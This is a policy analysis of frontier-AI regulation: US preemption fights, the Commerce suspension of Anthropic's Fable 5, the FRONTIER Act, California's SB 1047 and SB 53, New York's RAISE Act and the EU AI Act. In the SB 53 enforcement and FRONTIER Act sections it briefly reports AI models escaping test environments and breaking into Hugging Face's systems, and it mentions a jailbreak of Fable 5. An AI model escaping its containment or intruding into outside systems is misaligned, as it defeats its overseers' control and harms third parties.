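Congress first tried to block state AI laws in May 2025, when the House passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a large tax and spending bill that contained a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state laws that regulate AI. Senate Republicans turned the moratorium into a condition on federal broadband money, and two of them briefly agreed to shorten it to five years. The deal collapsed, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium from the bill. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Ted Cruz, the moratorium's leading advocate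 in the Senate, voted with the 99 once the moratorium had clearly lost. Supporters then tried and failed to attach preemption to the annual defence bill, according to AI Tool Briefing's *Great American AI Act*.

A president cannot repeal a state law, but Trump's order of 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, directed the Attorney General to create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court, and directed Commerce to list the laws it considered onerous. States with such laws stood to lose some broadband funding. The Justice Department later joined a suit by xAI against a Colorado law, as the law firm Pillsbury (2026) noted, but that law deals with algorithmic discrimination, not catastrophic risk. Developers still had to obey a state law until a court blocked it, but the order made state rules less likely to last and perhaps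 less attractive to propose.

The order also called for a legislative proposal, which the White House (2026) published on 20 March. The White House asked Congress to bar states from regulating AI development and from penalising developers when other people use their models unlawfully. States would keep their general laws on matters such as fraud and child protection, their zoning powers and control over their own use of AI. Congress would set a "minimally burdensome national standard" but create no new federal body to write AI rules. On the national security dangers of frontier models, the White House asked only that the relevant agencies have the expertise to understand them and make plans, in consultation with developers. The proposal would therefore preempt state regulation of frontier AI development with almost no federal standard to replace it.

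### Paying for preemption

In August 2025 technology investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a super PAC, which is a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It started with more than $100 million in commitments, and its main backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The group wanted a single national framework in place of state laws. It first set out to defeat Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act. Spending against one sponsor may also deter legislators in other states from sponsoring similar bills.

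The industry wasn't united. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

Leading the Future's backers presumably took state laws seriously in 2025, when the federal threat was at its lowest, since people rarely commit $100 million to prevent something they consider impossible. The money is much weaker evidence of what any particular developer expected. Brockman's donations were not OpenAI's, and investors in hundreds of start-ups have reasons unrelated to frontier safety to oppose state AI laws. Like lobbying, the spending can also replace safety work, since a company whose allies can defeat a bill's sponsor has less need to show the legislature a safety framework.

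### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Federal pressure could also discourage caution. Anthropic's contracts barred the use of its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the company refused to loosen those terms. The administration held that a private company's rules should not constrain military policy, according to eWeek's summary in *Anthropic vs Washington*. In February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a designation no American company had received before, according to the R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*.

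In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

These limits concerned what a customer could do with the models and were separate from the promises about dangerous capabilities in Anthropic's safety framework. But the dispute showed other developers that the government could punish them for keeping a restriction it disliked. In the bargaining model, such punishment gives developers more to lose by making promises, so the same threat of regulation leads them to make fewer.

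### Mythos and the order of 2 June

The administration's attitude began to change in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos. The model could find thousands of unknown weaknesses in widely used software, faster than defenders could repair them. Anthropic restricted it to a small group of trusted partners, such as banks and large technology companies. O'Brien reports that the Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve soon afterwards called Wall Street chief executives to an urgent meeting about the model.

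On 5 May the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's successor to the AI Safety Institute, signed voluntary testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements revised earlier partnerships. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026).

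The administration had spent a year removing AI rules. It changed course because officials learned what a model could do, not because of a disaster. This supports one part of the threat view, that something other than an accident can raise the threat of binding rules. It is weaker evidence on whether companies change their conduct because of that threat or because of general alarm, since Mythos also worried Anthropic, which held the model back before the government had ordered anything.

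The first attempt at an executive order failed. Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May, with technology executives attending, but cancelled the event hours beforehand. He told reporters that America was leading China and that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead. David Sacks, his AI adviser, had reportedly led the opposition to the text.

On 2 June Trump signed a revised version without a ceremony. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of models' hacking ability to decide which count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order bars using it to require a licence or clearance for new models.

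The rejected draft had allowed 90 days. According to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, Sacks called the change "a game changer" because developers could now take part without delaying a release. If he was right, taking part placed little burden on them. A former counsel to the Vice President, writing for the lobbying firm BGR in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), considered the shorter window a minor win for the industry and the rest of the order largely unchanged.

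Some lawyers and analysts doubted that the scheme was as voluntary as it looked. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, pointed out that a company can decline to share its model but can't decline the NSA's label or see the test behind it. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the scheme a voluntary framework with mandatory implications. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute worried that the government could use the NSA's discretion against companies it was in dispute with, such as Anthropic. These concerns suggest that a refusal might have consequences, but the order sets no penalty for one.

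Agencies had until 1 August to design the testing framework. The Next Web's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* reports that, according to a White House official, they met the deadline. On 4 August, companies including Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic went to Washington to review the current draft, according to Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). The White House did not plan to publish the framework, so outsiders can't tell how demanding the tests are or compare them with the tests that developers promise in their own frameworks.

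### The government switches off a model

Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. They were versions of the same model, but Fable, the one for general use, had more safeguards. Three days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either one. To comply, Anthropic had to disable both models for every customer.

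In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the government's letter gave no specific reason. The company believed the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, which essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws. It said that other public models could find the same weaknesses, and that applying this standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic had an interest in this account, and the government didn't publish its own.

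The legal basis was probably the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It lets the Commerce Department tell a company in a private letter that it needs a licence for a particular activity, and Just Security notes that officials have regularly used such letters to control sales of chips to China. Lawyers disagreed about whether this power extends to people using a model over the internet. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) thought the authority was plausible and the facts were unclear, while an essay in the Harvard Law Review argued that access to a hosted model fits the export rules poorly.

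The speed of the directive mattered more to the threat developers faced than the legal doubt about it. The government had taken a leading model off the market in an evening, though no bill had passed and no agency had written a rule. The R Street Institute described the directive as the mandatory preclearance that the 2 June order had disclaimed, with even less process.

In late June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Commerce could reimpose the controls if the company failed to do so. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic also described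 new pre-release testing with the government and a common scale for jailbreak severity, which it had begun to develop with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

This episode resembles Segerson and Miceli's bargaining model more closely than anything else in federal policy since 2023. An official with the power to impose a burden on the company lifted it in exchange for promises, which came within eighteen days. The threat clearly influenced what Anthropic promised in public. Its effect on what the company did is less clear, since Anthropic said it had already worked with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers for weeks before the launch. Anthropic also had other reasons to settle the dispute. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, which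 would be difficult if the government might turn off its main product.

The government also put pressure on OpenAI, which agreed to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners and delay the full launch. Altman said the process wasn't "optimal". OpenAI published its own blueprint for federal rules that month. By late June, OpenAI and Anthropic were both asking the administration to replace case-by-case decisions with a codified review process, according to Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026). Anthropic had said in its statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in statute. A company that has just lost its best model because of an unexplained letter may well prefer a strict law with hearings and deadlines. Developers' support for regulation in the summer of 2026 is therefore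 poor evidence that they expected it to impose little burden.

### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. The 269-page draft would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years, Allison Mollenkamp of CQ-Roll Call reported. In exchange, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to publish safety frameworks, report accidents and submit to audits by organisations that CAISI licensed.

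The preemption terms drew most of the opposition. More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against them. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

Obernolte and Trahan responded with a shorter bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925). Obernolte introduced it on 23 July with Trahan and four other members, making three Republicans and three Democrats in all. The bill sorts developers into three tiers, and developers in the higher tiers must also meet the duties of the tiers below (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

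| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Over the past three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly audit of compliance with it |
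| Very large frontier developer | Over the past three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed verification organisation to judge whether its safety measures are adequate |

The two outside checks would affect companies' promises differently. The yearly auditor would check whether a company follows its own framework. With a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day, that would give the company reason to remove any promise it might break. The verification organisation would judge whether the framework ensures that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, a standard that leaves plenty of room for judgement. It would report to the company and the government at least every six months. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license these organisations and set minimum requirements for the frameworks.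 A company between the two upper thresholds would face the auditor and the minimum requirements, but no one would have a duty to ask it for more.

Daniel King, a research fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, supports the bill but finds two gaps in its coverage. A start-up could spend far more than $10 billion and still escape the top tier because it had no revenue yet. The Under Secretary could also raise the 10^26 threshold but not lower it, even if better methods let developers build equally dangerous models with less computing.

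The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, defined partly by a threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A first order would lapse after 45 days at most, and a final order after 90 unless the Secretary renewed it on fresh findings. The developer would get a hearing within weeks, at which the government would have to justify its action. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and wilful ones could lead to ten years in prison. These sanctions are much stronger than anything in Biden's executive order. But the bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That might have protected Anthropic in June, unless the government had argued that its concern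 about foreign hackers fell outside those grounds.

The preemption clause is narrower than the one in the June draft, but it has no end date. It covers only disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting, and leaves states free to regulate how people use AI. Its wording is ambiguous about state laws already in force. States could not "adopt or enforce" a law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on developers in these areas. King takes this to mean new state laws, but the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and an Illinois bill as the kind of statute the clause is aimed at. Developers would have to follow both the existing state laws and a more demanding federal one unless the clause displaces the state laws.

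In either case the bill would probably have raised the total threat to the largest developers at first, by adding licensed verification, emergency orders and daily penalties. It would also have made future state rules on the same subjects much less likely. A developer that feared an unpredictable series of state laws might accept stricter but predictable federal rules to avoid them. Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, objected to the preemption and the lack of a whistleblower channel. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI had judged the June draft "net-negative as written", but he called its successor "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced".

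One sponsor, Erin Houchin, justified the bill by pointing to an AI system that had broken out of its developer's test environment that week (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The incident may have improved the bill's chances, but its main idea of mandatory frameworks and licensed verifiers was already in the June draft.

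The bill's chances of passing were still modest at the end of July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House referred it to two committees the day it was introduced and lists no action since. Conservatives such as Roy opposed preemption. The White House had asked Congress in March not to create a new body to write AI rules, and this bill would give that power to a new official. For the largest developers, it was the most demanding federal measure since 2023 that had bipartisan sponsors and a full legal text, but they had good reason to doubt that it would pass soon, whereas Commerce could send another letter at any time.

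## California and New York: from SB 1047 to SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's legislature passed SB 1047, a complete AI safety bill, in August 2024, while Congress was working from outlines and discussion drafts. State Senator Scott Wiener had introduced the bill that February. Several leading developers are based in California and the others do business there, so a state law could reach nearly the whole American industry.

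### What SB 1047 required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations if the computing cost more than $100 million. The 10^26 figure was also the general threshold in Biden's executive order. The bill also covered models made by further training a covered model, if that took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the computing thresholds but not the cost thresholds, so a start-up with a small budget would have stayed outside the law however capable its model was.

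Before training began, a developer had to protect the model against theft, build the ability to shut it down promptly, and write a "safety and security protocol". The protocol had to describe tests for whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm" and the conditions under which the developer would shut the model down. Critical harm included mass casualties from a biological weapon and at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The protocol had to be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer was following it. The developer had to follow it as written and publish a copy, with redactions for trade secrets and public safety.

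Under SB 1047, a developer could have fully followed its own safety protocol and still broken the law, because the bill separately required developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of it. In judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered the quality of its protocol, including whether it was worse than those of companies with comparably powerful models.

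From January 2026, each developer would have had to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. A senior executive would have had to sign a yearly statement of compliance, and the developer would have had to report any safety incident to the Attorney General within 72 hours.

The penalty for a first violation could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and the penalty for a later one could reach 30%. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, that is up to $10 million and then $30 million. These penalties applied only if the violation had caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The Attorney General could also ask a court for damages or for an order to stop a violation.

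### The August amendments

SB 1047 was stricter in April, when it would have created a new agency, the Frontier Model Division, and made developers certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. In mid-August the Assembly's appropriations committee removed both provisions. It also replaced the duty to give "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe with a duty of reasonable care, which courts already apply in negligence cases. Finally, it removed the Attorney General's power to seek penalties for unsafe practices that had not yet led to harm or imminent danger.

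That last change probably reduced the threat most. A developer that neglected its protocol without causing an accident now risked little more than a court order. After a catastrophe, a developer would have faced lawsuits from the victims as well as the state's penalty, and the lawsuits could easily have cost it more. The timing of the audits became less favorable to developers, though. Amendments to an earlier version, described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047*, would have started the audits in 2028, but the final text started them in 2026.

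Anthropic had asked for several of these changes. In a July letter, it argued that the state should hold companies responsible for catastrophes they cause, taking the quality of their safety protocols into account, instead of policing their practices beforehand. After the amendments, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain.

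OpenAI opposed the bill even as amended. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should set rules about national security. Google and Meta also opposed it. Meta's main concern was that developers who released their models' weights publicly might be held responsible for what others did with them. The bill partly met this objection. Its shutdown requirement covered only copies that the developer controlled, and it excluded harm to which the developer's model had not materially contributed. But it still required developers to take reasonable care that altered copies didn't pose an unreasonable risk, which is difficult once the weights are public.

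Wiener replied to OpenAI that he was only asking companies to do the testing they had already promised. If so, the testing would have added little to their costs, and the companies that opposed SB 1047 had more reason to fear losing their discretion. Under a voluntary framework, a company decides how much risk is acceptable and can change its mind, whereas SB 1047 would have let a court judge that decision.

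### How likely was it, and why did Newsom veto it?

The Assembly passed the final bill by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate by 30 to 9 the next day. Newsom signs more than 80% of the bills that reach him, but SB 1047's chances were almost certainly lower, because most of those bills have no powerful opponents. Eight of California's members of Congress intervened in the debate over SB 1047, which Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, calls unusual. On 17 September Newsom said publicly that he was worried about a chilling effect on open-source developers.

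An informed developer might reasonably have put the chance that the governor would sign SB 1047 at anywhere from a third to two thirds for most of that month. A prediction market price would be less precise than it looks, because it would only record traders' guesses about his decision, and companies with lobbyists in Sacramento may have known more. On the forestalling model, that uncertainty should have made August and September 2024 a high point for voluntary promises. SB 1047 would also have cost developers much more than any later state law.

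Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a company used its model in a high-risk setting, and so would apply strict standards to even basic functions of a large model. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems were developing.

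Not all of Newsom's reasons for the veto supported a weaker law. Covering small models would have extended the rules to more companies, including the start-ups whose investors had campaigned against the bill. Critics of the veto suspected that the industry's opposition mattered more than the stated reasons, but this is hard to prove or disprove. Newsom agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he asked a group of experts to propose a better approach. The veto therefore made a strict law less likely, but some form of law was still possible.

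### SB 53

The experts reported in June 2025, and Wiener rewrote another bill, SB 53, around their recommendations. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), describes the revised bill as a "very light-touch approach" based on transparency. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

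The law keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations, but its main duties apply only to developers that also have more than $500 million in yearly revenue, counting their affiliates. These developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe, among other subjects, how the company sets its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what it does when a model reaches one, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects unreleased model weights. The law doesn't set the capability thresholds or prescribe what the company must do when a model reaches one.

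With each new model, the developer must publish a summary of the risk assessments required by its framework. Every few months it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. The developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, although statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt.

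SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. SB 1047 would have protected employees generally, including contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on such risks. Under SB 53, an engineer on another team who notices a danger may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) traces the narrower eligibility to late amendments.

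Those amendments also dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the Assembly committee. They took the assessments of internal use out of public view as well. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

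| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (in force 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply to | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing | Developers of models above 10^26 operations with revenue above $500 million |
| Required level of safety | Reasonable care, and no release at an unreasonable risk | Whatever the company's framework promises |
| Before training | Protocol, security and shutdown capability | No separate approval or shutdown duty |
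| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training computing, then 30%, if there was harm or imminent danger | $1 million per violation |

For a developer that already had a framework, SB 53 mostly meant paperwork and a few staff to track its commitments. SB 1047 would have added the cost of auditors and the larger potential cost of a court finding a profitable model too dangerous to release. For a $1 billion training run, SB 1047's maximum penalty for a first violation was a hundred times SB 53's, though SB 53's penalty can apply even if no one was hurt.

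To use invented figures, if SB 1047 would have cost a developer $200 million and had an even chance of passing, its expected cost was $100 million. If SB 53 cost the same developer $20 million, it was only a fifth as threatening, even if it was certain to pass. Wiener and his allies accepted a cheaper law to get one that could pass, so regulation became more likely partly because its cost fell. The chance of binding rules in California reached 100% in September 2025, but the threat companies felt had probably peaked a year earlier.

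The companies' positions softened along with the bill. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. OpenAI asked California to treat companies as compliant if they had made certain commitments to the federal government or signed the EU's code of practice. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that includes Google and Meta, opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. Meta set up a political committee in August 2025 to support California candidates who favoured lighter AI regulation, but called the law a positive step after it was signed.

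There had been no AI disaster when California passed SB 53, so legislators can impose safety rules on this industry without one, though they seemed to need a bill that the industry could accept.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York repeated this sequence more quickly. Like SB 1047, the version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It allowed penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December after legislators agreed to replace much of its text with language close to SB 53's. They passed those amendments early in 2026, and the amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

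Like SB 53, New York's RAISE Act requires developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish a safety framework and follow it. They will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers and can write rules.

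A company that already complies with SB 53 will have to do little more than report faster and deal with a second regulator. The new office may matter more in the long run than the fines, because it could add requirements without a legislative vote. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the amended act while asking for a federal standard, whereas Google and Meta mostly left the argument to trade groups. From June to December 2025, however, developers faced a much stricter New York bill that needed only the governor's signature to become law. Any framework a company revised in those months has to be read with both versions in mind.

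Illinois has since passed a third law of this kind. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the other two because all three rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

### A reason to promise less

A law that punishes a company for breaking its own framework makes each promise in it more expensive. Suppose a developer is considering a promise that outside experts will test every new model for four weeks before release. It plans ten releases a year and expects to be too rushed to keep the promise for one of them. Without a law, breaking the promise would embarrass it somewhat. Under SB 53, it could also face a penalty of up to $1 million. If the Attorney General has an even chance of noticing and taking action, the promise carries an expected penalty of up to $500,000 a year.

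The developer can avoid this by writing that it "may invite outside experts to test models where appropriate". It can still give the experts four weeks with nine of the ten models, but it no longer breaks the law over the tenth. A rival that neither promises nor does outside testing is just as safe from a penalty. A more demanding framework therefore gives a company more ways to violate SB 53.

A $500,000 fine is small for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, and an investigation and the headlines about it would probably cost more. A $1 million fine would do little to make a company keep a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or releasing models if safeguards are not adequate, if the model were worth billions. But the company's lawyers might still delete the commitment in advance to avoid the fine, because deleting it costs almost nothing.

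SB 53's defenders can reply that the law limits how far a company can retreat. The framework must cover the required subjects, so a developer can't leave out its capability thresholds. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new text with a justification within 30 days, and journalists and campaigners can compare the two versions. A company that promises little also looks worse than rivals that promise more. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes generating evidence for later policy as one of the law's main purposes. A thin framework is also evidence, and might lead legislators to demand more.

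This reply is more convincing about deletions than about vague wording. A company has to describe its approach to outside evaluation, but it could meet that requirement by writing "we consider it case by case." Ziosi still lists how detailed the frameworks should be among the choices California has to make. The public also can't scrutinize the risk assessments of internal use, because those go to the state in confidence.

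SB 1047 would also have given developers a reason to promise little, because it required them to follow their protocols as written. But it would have given them a reason to write strong protocols too, since a weak one would have counted against a developer in court, especially if competitors had better ones. That reason would have weakened if all the companies had relaxed their protocols together, because no company's protocol would have looked inferior. SB 53 has no comparable standard, so the pressure to promise more has to come from the public, other laws or the fear of a stricter law.

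### Enforcement so far

California seems not to have fined anyone under SB 53 yet. The most detailed public allegation comes from the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies. In September 2026 it accused OpenAI of violating the law at least three times, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026).

In May OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet the law's requirements. OpenAI promised in it to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, without publishing a tier for any of them. It did assess them under its older Preparedness Framework, which doesn't cover loss of control. OpenAI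 said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53, and described the newer framework as an explanation of how its practices fit the regulations.

If the Midas Project is right, OpenAI faces penalties only because it promised to assign tiers. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," the group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune. A framework that described the same four dangers without mentioning tiers would probably have satisfied the law and given him much weaker grounds for complaint. His complaint also shows public scrutiny working as the law's defenders hope, because he could compare a published promise with published reports. At the maximum rate, three violations would cost OpenAI $3 million.

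In July, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California said the incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, as Pho notes. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. SB 1047 would probably have required a report, because its definition included autonomous behaviour and serious failures of technical controls that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). It was the first major developer to ask for changes to the law.

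On 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the break-in under older laws. The heading of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance statutes, not SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own internal policies. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that he wants a court to order changes and make the company give up profits from the practices. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major developer has identified. OpenAI may not be the only target, since Bonta said in September that his office was "looking very closely" at Anthropic too, Cheng (2026) reports in *Rob Bonta*.

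The suit extends the incentive to promise less beyond SB 53, because unfair competition law covers misleading statements wherever a company makes them, including in blog posts and voluntary policies. The civil penalty is at most $2,500 per violation, but courts can count many violations in one campaign of misleading statements, so the total can far exceed $1 million. If Bonta wins on these grounds, a developer that moves a promise from its legally required framework to a voluntary document will still be liable for breaking it, and could avoid liability only by keeping the promise or not making it.

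### What federal preemption would change

The White House's proposal of March 2026 would probably remove the framework duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act and put little in their place. Developers could rewrite or withdraw their frameworks without giving any state a reason, and breaking one would no longer be a violation in itself. They would have less incentive to limit their promises, but also less obligation to publish anything. Suits like Bonta's over misleading statements might survive, because states would keep their general laws against fraud. The FRONTIER Act would instead move the duty to follow a framework into federal law. For the largest developers, its licensed verifiers would also restore something close to the outside standard that California lost when Newsom vetoed SB 1047.

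## The European Union's AI Act and its code of practice

The European Union agreed on binding rules for frontier models in December 2023 as part of its AI Act, almost two years before California enacted SB 53. The European Commission, the EU's executive, had proposed the Act in 2021 to regulate particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. Legislators added rules for the models themselves after ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, as Bertuzzi (2026) recounts in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* There had been no disaster to prompt these rules, and they nearly failed because France, Germany and Italy argued in November 2023 that model developers should regulate themselves through codes of conduct. The compromise made the duties binding but left most of the detail to a voluntary code of practice.

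### Which developers the Act reaches

The Act applies its strictest model rules to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations has such capabilities. A company can contest this by showing that its model doesn't present a systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also add a model below this threshold to the category.

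The Act's compute threshold is a tenth of the one in Biden's executive order and the California and New York laws, low enough to include GPT-4. The Act also has no minimum revenue, and it applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that the EU's rules cover more models, risks and kinds of harm than any American state law.

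*Article 55*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a company to test its model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and to assess and reduce any systemic risks from developing, releasing or using it. The company must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It must also protect the model and the computers that hold it from attack.

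A company that breaks these rules intentionally or negligently can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the European Commission's *Article 101*. The €15 million limit applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million, whereas SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation. Because the limit depends on all of a company's sales, not just AI sales, Google could owe far more than Anthropic for the same violation.

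A developer that finds the rules too costly can stop offering its models in Europe, which no frontier developer could realistically do in California. Future compliance therefore can't cost a company more than the European market is worth to it. That market is worth a great deal to the largest developers, and Bertuzzi expects them to delay some European launches by a few weeks rather than leave.

### A threat that grew in steps

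| Date | Step | What developers faced |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Political agreement on the Act | Binding duties almost certain, details open |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force | A fixed date for the duties |
| 10 July 2025 | Experts publish the final code | A detailed account of how to comply |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin | Duties, but no fines yet |
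| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers begin | Inspections, limits on sales and fines |
| 2 August 2027 | Grace period for older models ends | The same for models released before August 2025 |

A European law was almost certain from December 2023, but the cost of complying with it was unclear until the code appeared, and enforcement didn't begin until 2026. On the forestalling model, developers had little reason after December 2023 to make promises in the hope of preventing the law. They had good reason to influence the code, because a milder code would make compliance cheaper.

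The threat of European rules grew as the threat of American federal rules collapsed. When Trump repealed Biden's order in January 2025, developers knew that European duties would begin that August. A developer's decision to keep its safety framework unchanged after the repeal is therefore little evidence for or against the view that the threat of binding rules strengthens these frameworks, unless its framework contained promises that the Act would never require.

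### What the code requires

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the safety and security chapter is specific to models with systemic risk. Independent experts, not Commission officials, led the drafting.

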